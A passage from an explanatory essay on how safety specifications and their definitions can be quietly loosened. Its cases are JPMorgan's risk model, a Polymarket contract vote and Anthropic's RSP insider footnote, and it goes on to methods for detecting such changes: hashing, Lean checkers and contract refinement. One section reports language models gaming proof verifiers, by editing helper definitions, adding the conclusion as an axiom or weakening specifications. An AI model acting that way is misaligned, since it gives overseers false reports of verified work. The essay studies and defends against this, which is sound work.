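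A less sinister explanation is that voters in the minority lose part of their stake, so somebody who expects most others to vote "yes" has an incentive to do the same whatever the facts are. The designers of such systems hope that voters will expect each other to give the true answer. But if a few large holders are known to favour one answer, that answer can become the safest vote.

The contract's wording also left some room for honest disagreement. In late February, officials on both sides had said they had agreed on terms, but the planned signing fell through after a quarrel at the White House. Voters could argue for "yes" if they took "agree" to mean accepting the terms, but had to vote "no" if they took it to mean a signed or confirmed deal. Some press accounts describe the contract as a bet on whether Ukraine would agree to a proposal, and others as a bet on whether a deal would be signed.

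Polymarket itself took the stricter view. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds* quotes its admission that the contract had "resolved against the expectations of our users". The result also went against a clarification Polymarket had published while people were still betting. According to Malwa (2025), writing for the news site CoinDesk, the company said on its Discord server that the contract had settled too soon because no deal had been confirmed. It still stood by UMA's vote and denied that this was a "market failure", which would have entitled users to refunds. It promised clearer rules but gave no details.

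So the company that wrote the condition paid out as if it had been met, despite believing that it had not. Clearer wording would have helped against an honest misreading, but not much against voters who were free to disregard the clarification they already had.

### Anthropic's definition of an insider

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out which safeguards its models need as they become more capable. Under the versions in force in 2025, a model needed the protections of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) if it crossed certain thresholds, such as being able to help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. ASL-3 includes a security standard meant to stop attackers from stealing the model's *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who has them run it.

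According to its policy page, Anthropic changed which attackers the standard had to stop on 14 May 2025. The old version explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning skilled employees under the control of a foreign government. An amended footnote excluded both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders. A sophisticated employee with no link to any government could now fall outside the standard, as could a state-compromised employee who was not especially sophisticated.

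In logical terms, the old exclusion required two properties together and the new one requires either of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 employees of a company count as sophisticated, that a foreign government could compromise 5, and that 2 people belong to both groups. The old wording leaves out 2 employees, and the new wording leaves out 30 + 5 − 2 = 33. (This ignores the difference between "sophisticated" and "highly sophisticated", which makes the old exclusion narrower still.)

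Removing attackers from the standard's scope can only make the requirement easier to meet, as can removing models from a worst-case class. Security arrangements that failed because a skilled employee could have stolen the weights would pass after the change.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), which took effect on 31 March, opens with its main commitment, a public promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risks "below acceptable levels". *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) repeats that commitment word for word, and someone who read only the executive summaries would not have known that anything had changed.

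Eight days later, on 22 May, Anthropic activated the ASL-3 protections for the first time when it released Claude Opus 4. According to Anthropic's report *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company's previous leading model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had not needed them, but it had begun to prepare because upcoming models were more likely to reach the threshold. Anthropic therefore amended the standard shortly before it had to meet it. No public record shows whether its security would have failed the earlier version.

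Anthropic called the amendment a "minor revision" and referred readers to the policy's changelog. There is a reasonable case for calling it minor. The standard had never covered the most determined state attackers, and an employee with legitimate access to the weights is among the hardest thieves to stop. If a company can't stop such an employee when a government is behind the theft, it may not be able to stop the same employee acting alone, in which case the old boundary drew a distinction that was hard to maintain in practice.

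Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, disagreed in a LessWrong post that May. He argued that the amended standard no longer required protection from employees who had access to systems that process model weights. On his reading, "sophisticated" described a kind of access that a large part of the technical staff might have, rather than the rare skill the word suggests. He did not know how many people had this access, and whether the revision was minor depends largely on that number. He also objected to the company weakening a requirement just before it applied.

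Such doubts predated the amendment. After Anthropic's first major rewrite of the policy, in October 2024, a commenter on the LessWrong post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* thought the company was unlikely to keep its original ASL-3 security commitments and asked whether they had already changed.

Greenblatt could make his argument within days because Anthropic had published the amendment, with a new version number and a note describing the change, before activating the standard. At JPMorgan, outsiders had to wait for a $2 billion loss and then for investigators with access to internal emails.

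Anthropic has since replaced most of the structure that the footnote belonged to. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February, and by 8 July the policy had reached *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Anthropic (2026) said the third version was meant to keep what had worked, improve what had not and make the company's decisions more transparent. The third version also dropped the pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate, as Semafor reported at the time. The policy now consists mainly of recommendations for the whole industry, a "Frontier Safety Roadmap", and regular risk reports with provisions for external review. The safety levels appear in an appendix of notes. Anyone relying on a statement that Anthropic "follows its policy" therefore also needs to know which version is meant.

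### Who approved the change, and who could have changed the limit

| Case | Who approved the change of meaning | Who could change the limit or text itself |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan | The Model Review Group | The chief executive and the chief risk officer, for the bank-wide limit |
| Polymarket | UMA token holders, by voting on the outcome | Polymarket, which wrote the contract and its clarification |
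| Anthropic | The board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | The same |

At JPMorgan, the approvals were badly out of proportion to the changes. Two of the most senior people in the bank had to agree to raise the bank-wide limit by 12% for about a week. But a technical unit could approve the new model, which halved the office's measured risk and had no expiry date. For the office's own positions, halving the measured risk had the same effect as doubling the limit. Dimon and Hogan knew from the email that a new model was coming and roughly what it would do. But the email mentioned the model as a reason not to worry about the temporary increase, and contained no request for them to decide whether the office should be allowed to take twice the risk.

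Moving approval of the model from the specialists to the two executives would not have been enough, because neither executive was in a position to find a sum in a spreadsheet where there should have been an average. The specialists could judge, at least in principle, whether the model was accurate, and the executives could judge how much risk the bank should take. The change needed both judgements, but bank rules on approving models dealt mainly with accuracy.

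Polymarket could write and clarify the contract's condition, but once the dispute went to a vote, token holders decided the outcome, and anyone with enough money could buy more tokens. People who had bet on the contract had no vote unless they also held tokens. An organisation that lets an outside body interpret its safety specification would similarly have little control over the specification's meaning if that body did not have to follow the organisation's clarifications.

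Of these cases, only Anthropic's change of meaning went through the procedure for changing the rule. The definition of an excluded insider was in a footnote to the policy, and the policy required the board to approve amendments in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees had no financial stake in the company. If the definition had been in an internal security manual, a manager might have been able to change it without a new version number or a public note.

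That procedure made the loosening visible, but it gave no one outside Anthropic a way to stop it. Anthropic had to meet the standard, and its own board approved the amendment. The people who would suffer if somebody stole the weights had no part in the decision.

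## Detecting that a model or definition has changed

Anthropic's new definition of an insider came with a new version number, but nothing in JPMorgan's limit showed that the risk model behind it had changed. Engineers can detect such changes to a verified specification by listing everything that determines its meaning and comparing the list before and after each update.

### Listing the dependencies

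Engineers start the list with the specification's text. For each term, they add the definition it refers to, then whatever that definition refers to, until they find nothing new. The table does this for the water works' safety text, which requires that in every model of the agreed class, the yearly probability that the controller harms a consumer stays below a limit.

| Words in the text | Definition | What the definition rests on |
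|---|---|---|
| "yearly" | The start and length of the period | The rule for deployments shorter than a year |
| "probability" | The verifier's method of bounding the risk | The verifier's version, its axioms and the required confidence level |
| "the controller" | The actions open to the controller | The mapping from its outputs to pumps and valves |
| "harms" | The default utility and the test for causation | The health records behind the default, and the weights, training data and cut-off of any network that recognises harm |
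| "a consumer" | The kinds of user who count | The customer register and the rule for new kinds of user |
| "every model of the agreed class" | The range of surge rates, the pipe models and the causal links | The river samples, including discarded ones, and the mapping from each meter to a quantity in the model |

Sensor mappings are definitions that are easy to forget because they look like wiring. Suppose a file records that meter 7 measures "chlorine at the last houses". If somebody changes the entry to meter 3, which sits beside the dosing pump, the same phrase now refers to freshly dosed water. A policy that leaves the last houses without chlorine could then appear to protect them.

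A branch of the list ends at something that refers to nothing further, such as a number, a table of readings or an axiom of the verifier. It can also end outside the computer, at the river or the meter itself. The river and the meter belong on the list too, although software can compare only their descriptions.

### Hashing the list

A *cryptographic hash function* turns a file of any size into a short number. SHA-256, which is widely used, produces 64 characters. The same file always gives the same result, changing one digit in the file gives a completely different result, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

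To cover the whole list with one hash, engineers start with the items that have no dependencies and work upwards. If an item *x* refers to the items *d*₁ to *d*ₖ, its hash is

H(*x*) = hash(content of *x*, H(*d*₁), …, H(*d*ₖ)).

Suppose somebody lowers the default utility from 0.7 to 0.5. The file containing that number gets a new hash. The definition of harm keeps the same wording, but its hash also changes because it includes the file's hash. The hash of the safety text changes for the same reason, whereas a hash of its wording alone would have stayed the same. A council member who noted the safety text's 64-character hash at the last vote can see that something has changed, and engineers can find the edited number by following the changed hashes down the list. If two definitions refer to each other, engineers have to treat them as a single item.

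This method also flags harmless edits, such as a corrected spelling in a comment. Engineers can avoid many of these alarms by hashing the parsed structure of a definition instead of its characters. Di, Chen and colleagues (2026) use such a hash in *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* to check whether a language model has altered a program's specification while writing a proof. They use the older function MD5, but people can deliberately construct two files with the same MD5 hash, so a safety specification would need a stronger function. Even with a stronger function, a different hash shows only that something has changed, and engineers need a separate test to find out whether the change is harmful.

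### The same wording over different definitions

People who use *proof assistants*, software for writing definitions, theorems and proofs, have dealt with this problem for years. In a proof assistant, a small program called the kernel checks every step. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) examined collections of test problems for Lean, a popular proof assistant, in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*. They stress that the kernel certifies only the formal statement, not that the statement means what its readers think.

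In Lean, changing the type of a variable can change what a theorem means without changing the line that states it. Suppose a theorem states that reserve − demand ≥ 0, to guarantee that a reserve tank covers the day's demand. If the two quantities are integers, the inequality is false whenever demand exceeds the reserve. If somebody redeclares them as natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), Lean replaces every negative difference with 0. Then 2 − 3 = 0, and the inequality is true even for an empty tank. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found several problems in published benchmarks whose meaning had silently changed because of natural-number subtraction.

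Definitions also change because a library improves. One problem in the benchmark ProofNet concerns "perfect sets". When ProofNet first came out, Lean's main mathematical library had no definition of the term, so the benchmark's creators wrote their own. A later version uses the definition since added to the library. Mathematicians move freely between the two definitions on paper, but in Lean they have to prove them equivalent before substituting one for the other. That is also a good standard for changes to a safety specification.

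A change can also be deliberate. *Adversarial inputs*, a page about Lean's type checker, warns that a minimal checker does not protect readers against declarations that are logically sound but designed to mislead them. For example, somebody might redefine a term so deep in the dependencies that no referee will look at it.

### How proof checkers compare statements

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem means. It recommends stricter checks when a proof might be malicious, and it includes unreviewed proofs by AI systems in this category. The mildest check is a mark in the editor showing that the kernel accepts the proof, given the definitions and axioms in the file and its imports. A stricter check is a command that lists every axiom the proof depends on, which Lean tracks automatically. The list also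 includes unfinished proofs, because Lean treats them as axioms.

Neither check compares the theorem with the one requested. The tools SafeVerify and Comparator do, and both have documentation on Reservoir, Lean's package index.

According to Reservoir's *SafeVerify*, the tool takes a target file with the agreed statements and a submission with the proofs, and rechecks the content of both with the kernel. It does not recheck imported files unless the user modifies the tool. For every declaration in the target, the submission must contain one with the same name, kind and type. Proofs may use only Lean's three standard axioms. Definitions must also have the same body, except those that the target leaves open for the submitter to fill in and complete definitions that rely on them. At the water works, leaving the default utility open would therefore also let the submitter change the definition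 of harm that uses it.

Comparator protects against more determined attempts to mislead. Reservoir's *Comparator* describes the steps:

1. The user writes a trusted *challenge* file that contains the theorem without its proof, and lists the permitted axioms. Somebody else supplies a *solution* file with the same theorem and a proof.
2. Comparator builds each file in a sandbox, which limits what the file's code can do to the computer, and exports the results.
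3. It checks that every declaration that the challenge's statement uses is the same in the solution.
4. It checks that the proof relies only on permitted axioms.
5. It replays the solution through Lean's kernel and, if the user wishes, through a second kernel that other people wrote independently.

If the agreed safety text and its definitions were used as the challenge, a certificate that set the default utility to 0.5 instead of 0.7 would fail at step 3, even if its proof were valid.

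This guarantee holds only if the challenge file and everything it imports can be trusted. Engineers who can edit the challenge can lower the default utility in it, and Comparator will then confirm that the certificate matches. Someone else therefore has to keep the trusted copy, or at least its hash. The checking tools need similar protection. The instructions for lean-eval, a Lean benchmark on Reservoir, pin the sandbox, the export tool and Comparator to exact versions that nobody can alter afterwards.

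Comparator also can't check whether a solver has filled in a definition that the challenge leaves open as intended. Suppose a solver must fill in a blank for whether a conjecture is true, then prove that the conjecture is equivalent to that answer. The intended answer is "true" or "false", but the solver can fill in the conjecture itself. The proof is then trivial, and Comparator accepts it. The documentation therefore requires an additional check of every such solution, possibly by a human.

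### Language models that make the statement easier

Developers increasingly train language models to write formal proofs, rewarding them when the verifier accepts the result. A model can earn this reward without proving the theorem, by weakening the specification or assuming what it was supposed to prove.

The Meituan LongCat Team (2026), in *LongCat-Flash-Prover*, measured how far this can go. During training, the share of proofs that passed suddenly surged around step 80. The team found that its software checked whether Lean accepted the file and whether the target theorem was intact, but let the model edit everything around the theorem, including helper definitions. The researchers wrote a stricter checker that inspects the structure of the whole file, and resumed training from step 80. They then tested a model from each run on 1,024 training problems:

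| Proofs that pass | Original run, step 100 | Repaired run, step 96 |
|---|---|---|
| Lean accepts the file | 1,003 | 715 |
| The target theorem is also intact | 999 | 702 |
| The rest of the file also passes inspection | 286 | 499 |

In the original run, Lean accepted 717 files that failed a later check. Comparing the target theorem caught 4 of them, and inspecting the rest of the file caught the other 713. This is strong evidence that comparing a safety text's wording alone can't protect it. The stricter reward produced more genuine proofs, 499 instead of 286, but 203 of the repaired model's proofs still failed the final inspection even though they left the theorem intact.

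These figures come from a model whose training had rewarded the loophole. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) looked for similar behaviour in two general-purpose models, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. The models had to translate 303 logic problems from English into Lean and then prove them, with three runs per problem. When a model did both in one pass, the study found no evidence of systematic gaming. The models usually reported failure when they had no proof, even when the prompt hinted that a literal translation might not be enough.

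The results changed when the researchers fixed the translation before asking for the proof. GPT-5 added axioms to the fixed translation in 107 of 909 runs (about 12%). In 59 of the 105 cases analysed further, it added the conclusion itself as an axiom. It tended to do this after earlier proof attempts had failed. In one case GPT-5 completed such a proof but still answered "uncertain" because the added axiom was illegitimate, so the additions were not always attempts to deceive. Comparing the files from the two stages was enough to detect them.

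DeepSeek-R1 altered the fixed translation in only two runs, but sometimes mistranslated the problem initially. In one single-pass run, it turned "a design by Max" into a design that Max adores, and then proved the wrong answer. The AI judge that reviewed the translations missed this mistake. Comparing files could not have caught it either, because it was already in the original translation. The agreed version of a safety specification therefore needs careful human review before anyone records its hash.

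Researchers have seen similar failures with other verifiers, but have mostly reported individual cases, not rates. In a case study with Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, *Fewer Assumptions by Design* (2026) reports that unproved assumptions hid weakened specifications, which Verus still counted as verified. *LiveFMBench* (2026) describes a language model that weakened an assertion in a C program, apparently to pass the evaluation. Di and colleagues show a Verus proof in which a model assumed the property it had to prove.

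The usual safeguard is to compare the result with the original task. *TLA-Verus* (2026) lets a model add material for the proof but not delete anything from the task, and rejects new assumptions. *Growing an Agent/Prover Interface* (2026) also forbids new imports, because they can hide redefinitions, and recompiles each proof in a clean directory. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025) tells models not to change the conditions they have to prove and gives them a tool that reports cheating.

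Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, build the comparison into the reward. Their audit extracts the specification from the submitted program and requires an exact match with the one the model received. A program that verifies with its specification intact scores between 2 and 3, and an honest partial proof scores between 0 and 1. A program that verifies only because the model altered the specification scores between −1 and 0, less than an honest partial proof. The strict comparison did not prevent the model from learning. With this reward, the share of unseen tasks that their largest model solved in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, rose from 66.1% to 93.5%, counting only programs that passed both the verifier and the audit.

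An exact match works in these experiments because nobody has a legitimate reason to change the task. The definitions behind a safety specification sometimes have to change, however, and somebody then has to review the new version. Language models are not yet reliable reviewers. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) tested eight models on 460 examples of mathematics with formal translations, and the models often missed defects. A translation can look correct on its own and still misstate a definition that other results depend on, so reviewers also have to trace the dependencies.

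### ARIA's plan for storing models and proofs

ARIA's planned toolkit would track many of these dependencies automatically. In the 2026 programme thesis, Ammann proposes storing programs, specifications and proofs as structured objects instead of text files. A database could then record that the safety text refers to a particular version of the definition of harm, much as the hashed list does. Several people or AI agents could work on separate branches and merge them later. When two changes conflict, the system would identify the constraint they violate, whereas ordinary version control shows only which lines differ. The system would also preserve abandoned branches, so an auditor could see which alternatives somebody had tried before settling on a narrower model.

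The plan also includes "proof-aware writes", which let the database refuse a change that comes without a proof. Every theorem in the database would then be true, provided the proof checker and its axioms are sound. Checking would be incremental, so a new fact would not require rechecking everything. Ammann presents these features as goals, not finished software.

She also points out that a regulator who receives a proof from another organisation needs good reason to believe that it concerns the system in question. Including the hash of the full dependency list in the certificate would help, because the regulator could compare it with the hash of the system that the operator runs.

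### Why a valid proof is not enough

A database that demands a proof with every update can still accept a loosening. Suppose an engineer lowers the default utility from 0.7 to 0.5 and submits a proof that the current controller π₀ meets the limit under the new definition. The proof is correct, so the database accepts the update. In terms of permitted sets, the engineer has shown that

π₀ ∈ Perm(new).

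To rule out a loosening, somebody would have to prove a different claim, that every policy permitted now was also permitted before:

Perm(new) ⊆ Perm(old).

A proof about the current controller gives no information about other controllers. An engineer could even replace the limit with a statement true of every policy, which would make the proof trivial.

Requiring a proof for every update makes constraints easier to loosen than to tighten. If a change only adds policies to the permitted set, the current controller still complies, so the engineer can always expect a proof to exist. If a change removes policies, the current controller may be one of those removed, and the database will then reject the stricter definition until somebody builds a controller that satisfies it.

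A verified specification can leave much of a program's behavior open. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,910 verified methods (small units of code) from two Dafny benchmarks. It found that 3,323 of their specifications, or 85%, were weak, meaning that they allow two different results for the same input. One method calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too large, but its specification requires only that the answer not be negative. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the correct answer is 462, but a program that always answers 0 also passes verification.

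A weak specification is sometimes acceptable, since several results may be equally good, and benchmark exercises are not safety-critical systems. But Silva and colleagues also describe IronFleet, a verified distributed system whose specification did not require it to carry out each request exactly once. The original program did so anyway, but when other researchers disabled the code that filters out repeated requests, the faulty system still passed verification.

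Experts can miss such gaps even when they look for them. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) discusses a specification for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. The specification requires every element of the result to appear in both lists and forbids repetitions. Expert reviewers had labelled it strong, but a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it.

Lahiri argues that only the user can ultimately say whether a specification is correct, because nothing else records what the user wanted. He lists changes to existing software as an open problem. Someone who asks for a change wants particular behaviour to change, but usually also wants the existing code, tests and specifications to still apply elsewhere. A proof about the new version does not show that they still apply. An engineer who updates the definition of harm should therefore state which verdicts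 the update is meant to change, so that reviewers can look for unintended changes.

### What identity checks miss

Comparing hashes shows only whether a file has changed. If the pipes corrode, the river becomes more polluted or a meter drifts out of calibration, the hash stays the same, and the model may be false even though nobody has edited it. Recording the date and source of each assumption would show reviewers which ones are old, but detecting the change itself requires new measurements.

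Another weakness is that the list may be incomplete. If it includes the address of the customer register but not its contents, somebody can delete a district from the register without changing the hash. If an AI model on a supplier's servers decides what counts as harm, the supplier may replace it under the same name, and the engineers have no file to hash. Rerunning the verification on an isolated computer that contains only the listed items can reveal some omissions. The run will fail if it needs the register or the supplier's model. But it won't reveal that a meter's calibration record is missing, because the verifier never reads that record.

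The verifier's version is easy to overlook too. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a bug in Lean versions before 4.20.0 that let a search command report success even though the kernel had not checked a complete proof. At least three of the proofs claimed by the developers of the AI system DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this bug. A corrected version of Lean would have rejected them, even with the same theorems and definitions.

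Finally, people can start using a word differently. Lahiri points out that "remove duplicates" can mean keeping one copy of each repeated item or deleting every item that occurs more than once. For the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, the first reading gives 1, 2, 3, 4 and the second gives 1, 3, 4. A team could drift from one reading to the other without editing its instructions. At the water works, the definition of harm might refer to illnesses that local clinics record as waterborne. If the clinics stop recording mild cases, the limit covers fewer people even though its definition hasn't changed. The engineers would find this out only by asking the clinics what they now record.

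## Testing whether a change weakens the guarantee

Engineers can tell from a changed hash that a model or definition is different, but not whether the change loosens the constraint. To test that directly, they can compare the permitted sets before and after the change. The two sets can be equal, the new one can be smaller or larger, or each can contain policies that the other excludes.

### Four possible outcomes

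Suppose the controller at the water works can only set one constant dose *d*, in milligrams per litre. In an invented model, its yearly probability of harming someone, in thousandths, is

*h*(*d*) = *p*/*d* + *b* × *d*.

Here *p*/*d* is the harm from pathogens, which falls as the dose rises, and *b* × *d* is the harm from chlorine by-products, which rises with it. The limit is 1 in 1,000. The table compares an old model with four possible replacements.

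| Model | *p* | *b* | Permitted doses | Compared with the old set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 to 2 | – |
| Summer and winter surges listed separately | 0.25 + 0.15 | 0.4 | 0.5 to 2 | equal |
| Surges more common | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 to 1.5 | smaller |
| Surges rarer | 0.225 | 0.4 | 0.25 to 2.25 | larger |
| Surges rarer, by-products more dangerous | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 to 1 | neither contains the other |

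The last two rows are loosenings. If the current dose is 1, rerunning the verifier on it won't reveal either one, because that dose passes in all five models. Testing a dose of 0.4 reveals both, because its harm is 1.16 in 1,000 in the old model but only 0.72 and 0.82 in 1,000 in the last two rows.

Software already makes this comparison for access rules, which set who may open which files. Amazon Web Services (AWS) uses an open-source language called Cedar for such rules, and its *Introducing Cedar Analysis* describes a tool that sorts edits into the same four outcomes. In its example, a photo-sharing site lets users see their own photos and any public image files. A developer splits this rule into three shorter ones, one of which blocks private photos. The tool reports that the new rules are less permissive, because owners can no longer see their own private photos.

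The tool relies on an SMT solver, a program that looks for values that make a formula true or proves that there are none. To detect a loosening, the formula has to state that the new rules allow a request that the old rules don't. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) describes verified software that turns the solver's answer into a concrete request, so that developers can see what went wrong. On 8 example applications, the solver took less than 40 milliseconds per query, and the analyses found potential mistakes in 3 of them.

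These comparisons cover only the rules, not the data they refer to. In Torlak's example, a rule on an online learning platform lets everyone take introductory computer science courses. If someone moves a course out of the computer science category, the rule no longer gives anyone access to it, although the rule hasn't changed.

### Finding one policy or proving there is none

Engineers can prove that a change is a loosening by finding just one policy that fails verification with the old world model and passes with the new one.

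The training loop that develops new controllers could also search for such a policy. It would look for the policy that has the highest risk under the old model while still passing under the new one. If that risk exceeds the limit, the change is a loosening, and the excess indicates how serious it is. In the table's fourth row, where surges are rarer, the search would find a dose of 0.25, which has a risk of 1.7 in 1,000 under the old model.

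Proving that no such policy exists is much harder because the claim covers every policy. Suppose a controller chooses between two doses based on the last three readings of a meter with ten possible values. There are 10³ = 1,000 combinations of readings, so there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, possible policies. That is too many to test one at a time, and an unsuccessful search proves little. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that after several months of evaluation, users still got round ChatGPT's safety precautions within a day of its release.

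Cedar's designers kept the language simple enough for a solver to settle such questions. Engineers can't count on a solver to do this for a world model that combines probabilities, physical equations and neural networks. They can try to prove a relation between the old and new versions that rules out any loosening. Such a proof covers every policy at once, but failing to find one doesn't show that the change weakens the guarantee.

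### Assuming no more and promising no less

Engineers often divide a system into components and write a contract for each one. *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) defines an *assume-guarantee contract* as a pair (*A*, *G*) of sets of behaviours. A component meets the contract if each of its behaviours that lies in *A* also lies in *G*. A new contract (*A*₂, *G*₂) *refines* an old one (*A*₁, *G*₁) if

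*A*₂ ⊇ *A*₁ and *G*₂ ⊆ *G*₁.

In other words, the new contract's assumptions are no stronger than the old one's, and its guarantees are no weaker. A larger set *A* is a weaker assumption because it rules out fewer behaviours.

This prevents a loosening because any component that meets the new contract also meets the old one. If such a component has a behaviour in *A*₁, that behaviour is also in *A*₂, so it is in *G*₂ and therefore in *G*₁. This holds for every component, including controllers that nobody has built yet.

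Suppose the old contract for a chlorine controller assumes that the meter is accurate to within 0.2 milligrams per litre, and guarantees at least 0.3 milligrams per litre at the last houses. A new contract that gives the same guarantee with a meter error of up to 0.3 is a refinement. A contract that guarantees 0.5 but assumes an error of at most 0.1 is not a refinement, even though its guarantee is stronger, because a controller could meet it and still add no chlorine whenever the meter is off by 0.15, which the old contract forbade.

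Before comparing two contracts, engineers must *saturate* them by adding to *G* every behaviour outside *A*. Otherwise the test can reject a harmless rewording. For example, "assuming the power is on, the pump runs" places the same demand on the pump as "assuming nothing, the pump runs if the power is on". But only the second version's *G* includes behaviours with the power off, so the two guarantees differ until saturation adds those behaviours to the first.

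Contracts also save work in large systems, because engineers who refine one component's contract don't have to re-examine the unchanged components. When contracts are combined, the combined promise consists of the behaviours that all the individual promises allow. Refining one contract never enlarges this set or shrinks the combined set of assumed behaviours, so the new contract for the whole system refines the old one. *ScenicProver* (2025) applies the refinement rule to systems with learned components.

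The world model is part of a contract's assumptions. If engineers remove a model from the class, they strengthen the assumption, and the refinement test fails, as the monotonicity result would suggest. The test can also fail when the change loosens nothing, if the stronger assumption excludes only behaviours that the old contract already allowed.

### Models with different states

Contract refinement requires both contracts to describe behaviours in the same terms. If one model tracks litres and the other only "low", "medium" and "high", engineers first have to relate their states. Dalrymple and colleagues define such a relation, called a *sound abstraction*, in a footnote. It has four parts:

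- a detailed model *f* : *X* → Δ*X*, which gives a probability distribution over next states for each state in *X*
- an abstract model *g* : *Y* → Δ*Y*, with its own set of states *Y*
- a relation *a* : *X* → 𝒫*Y*, which links each detailed state to the abstract states that can represent it
- the condition *f* ∘ *a* ⪯ *a* ∘ *g*, in which both sides read from left to right

The condition compares two ways of getting from a detailed state to an abstract prediction. The first is to take a step in the detailed model and then translate the result. The second is to translate the state and then take a step in the abstract model. The second must allow everything the first can produce. If the model has a controller, the condition must hold for every action.

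Suppose a reserve tank that is 35% full has a 10% chance of running low within an hour, and one that is 60% full has a 1% chance. The abstract model groups both states as "medium". If it returns a set of distributions, as Appendix B allows, a sound version includes every probability from 1% to 10%. A version that uses the average, 5.5%, is unsound because it understates the risk when the tank is 35% full.

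Replacing a detailed model with a sound abstraction can't loosen a constraint if each abstract state is rated at least as harmful as any detailed state it represents. The abstract model allows every behavior the detailed one allows, so a policy that is safe under the abstract model is also safe under the detailed one.

Replacing an abstract model with a more detailed one usually loosens the constraint. Suppose the specification limits the hourly chance of running low to 5%. A policy that keeps the tank 60% full fails under the abstract model, where the worst case for "medium" is 10%, but passes under the detailed model. This loosening is justified if the detailed model is correct, but people tend to think of extra detail as a pure improvement and may not expect it to loosen anything.

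A relation can also satisfy the condition and be wrong. In the earlier example of a valve that sends water either to a drain or to the houses, both states behave alike, so a relation that swaps their names passes. People therefore have to check separately whether the relation identifies the harmful states correctly. *Event-B Agent* (2026) has a language model propose relations between abstract and detailed models. A model checker then searches for counterexamples and contradictions, and a theorem prover attempts the related proofs. These checks can expose an inconsistent relation, but a consistent one that swaps "drain" and "houses" would pass.

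Sometimes a new model is neither an abstraction of the old one nor a more detailed version of it. It would then be useful to prove that the new model approximates the old one within a known distance. In an April 2024 call for proposals, Dalrymple wanted ARIA's modelling language to support such proofs, along with proofs of sound abstraction and exact simulation. If two models' harm probabilities differ by at most 0.1 in 1,000 for every policy, then any policy with a harm probability of at most 0.9 in 1,000 in the new model has one of at most 1 in 1,000 in the old model. Verifying against the 0.9 limit would rule out a loosening, but could also forbid some policies that the old model permitted.

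### Adding new terms

If engineers add terms without changing the old definitions, they can test whether the result is a *conservative extension*, meaning that any statement in the old vocabulary that follows from the extended definitions already followed from the old ones. If "this policy meets the limit" is a statement in the old vocabulary, a conservative extension can't make it provable for a policy unless it was already provable for that policy.

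Suppose the old vocabulary contains "consumer" and "dialysis patient", and an engineer adds the term "medical user" with two rules:

- Every dialysis patient is a medical user.
- No medical user is a consumer.

Together, the two rules imply that no dialysis patient is a consumer. This statement is new but uses only the old vocabulary, so the extension is not conservative, and the limit no longer protects dialysis patients. Each rule looks like a harmless statement about the new term, especially if the two are in different files.

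Computer scientists have studied how hard it is to detect such consequences in *description logics*, which are restricted languages for defining categories. The basic one, ALC, combines categories with "and", "or", "not" and phrases such as "has some" and "has only". The results are discouraging:

| Language of the definitions | Difficulty of deciding whether an extension is conservative |
|---|---|
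| ALC with counting and inverse relations (ALCQI) | Double exponential time |
| ALC, extended by definitions that may name individual things (ALCO) | At least triple exponential time |
| ALC with all these features (ALCQIO) | Undecidable |

The first and last results come from the survey *Inseparability and Conservative Extensions of Description Logic Ontologies* (2018). *Separating Data Examples by Description Logic Concepts with Restricted Signatures* (2021) contains the middle one and also cites a double exponential lower bound for plain ALC. Double exponential time can grow like 2 to the power 2ⁿ, which is about 4 billion steps for *n* = 5 and about 10³⁰⁸ for *n* = 10. Undecidable means no program can answer correctly in every case.

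*Conservative Extensions in Horn Description Logics with Inverse Roles* (2020) studies the related question of whether new definitions lead to new answers to database queries. Checking this also takes double exponential time, even in Horn logics, which restrict the use of "or".

Finding a counterexample may not be easy either. According to the survey, the shortest statement that reveals a difference between two sets of ALC definitions can be triple exponentially long, which is too long for anyone to write down or review.

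These are worst cases, and engineers can avoid them by adding only explicit definitions of new names. A definition such as "A tanker household is a household that receives its water by tanker" is always conservative, because anyone can replace the new term with its definition wherever it occurs. Reviewers can quickly recognise definitions of this form.

The test can't determine how an old term applies to new things. If "farm worker" is a new term, the rule "no farm worker is a consumer" is conservative, and so is "every farm worker is a consumer". All eight ways of extending "consumer" to the three new kinds of user would pass. The test also doesn't apply when someone edits an existing definition, for example by lowering the default utility.

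### Updating a model and its proof together

Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, proposed changing a model and its safety proof in one operation, which they call a *verification-preserving model update*. Its inputs are a formula and a script that proves it. Its outputs are a new formula and a new script that proves the new formula. In their learning method, each formula has the form

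init → [{ctrl; plant}*] safe.

This means that if the system starts in a state satisfying *init*, then *safe* stays true however many times the controller (*ctrl*) acts and the physical world (*plant*) responds.

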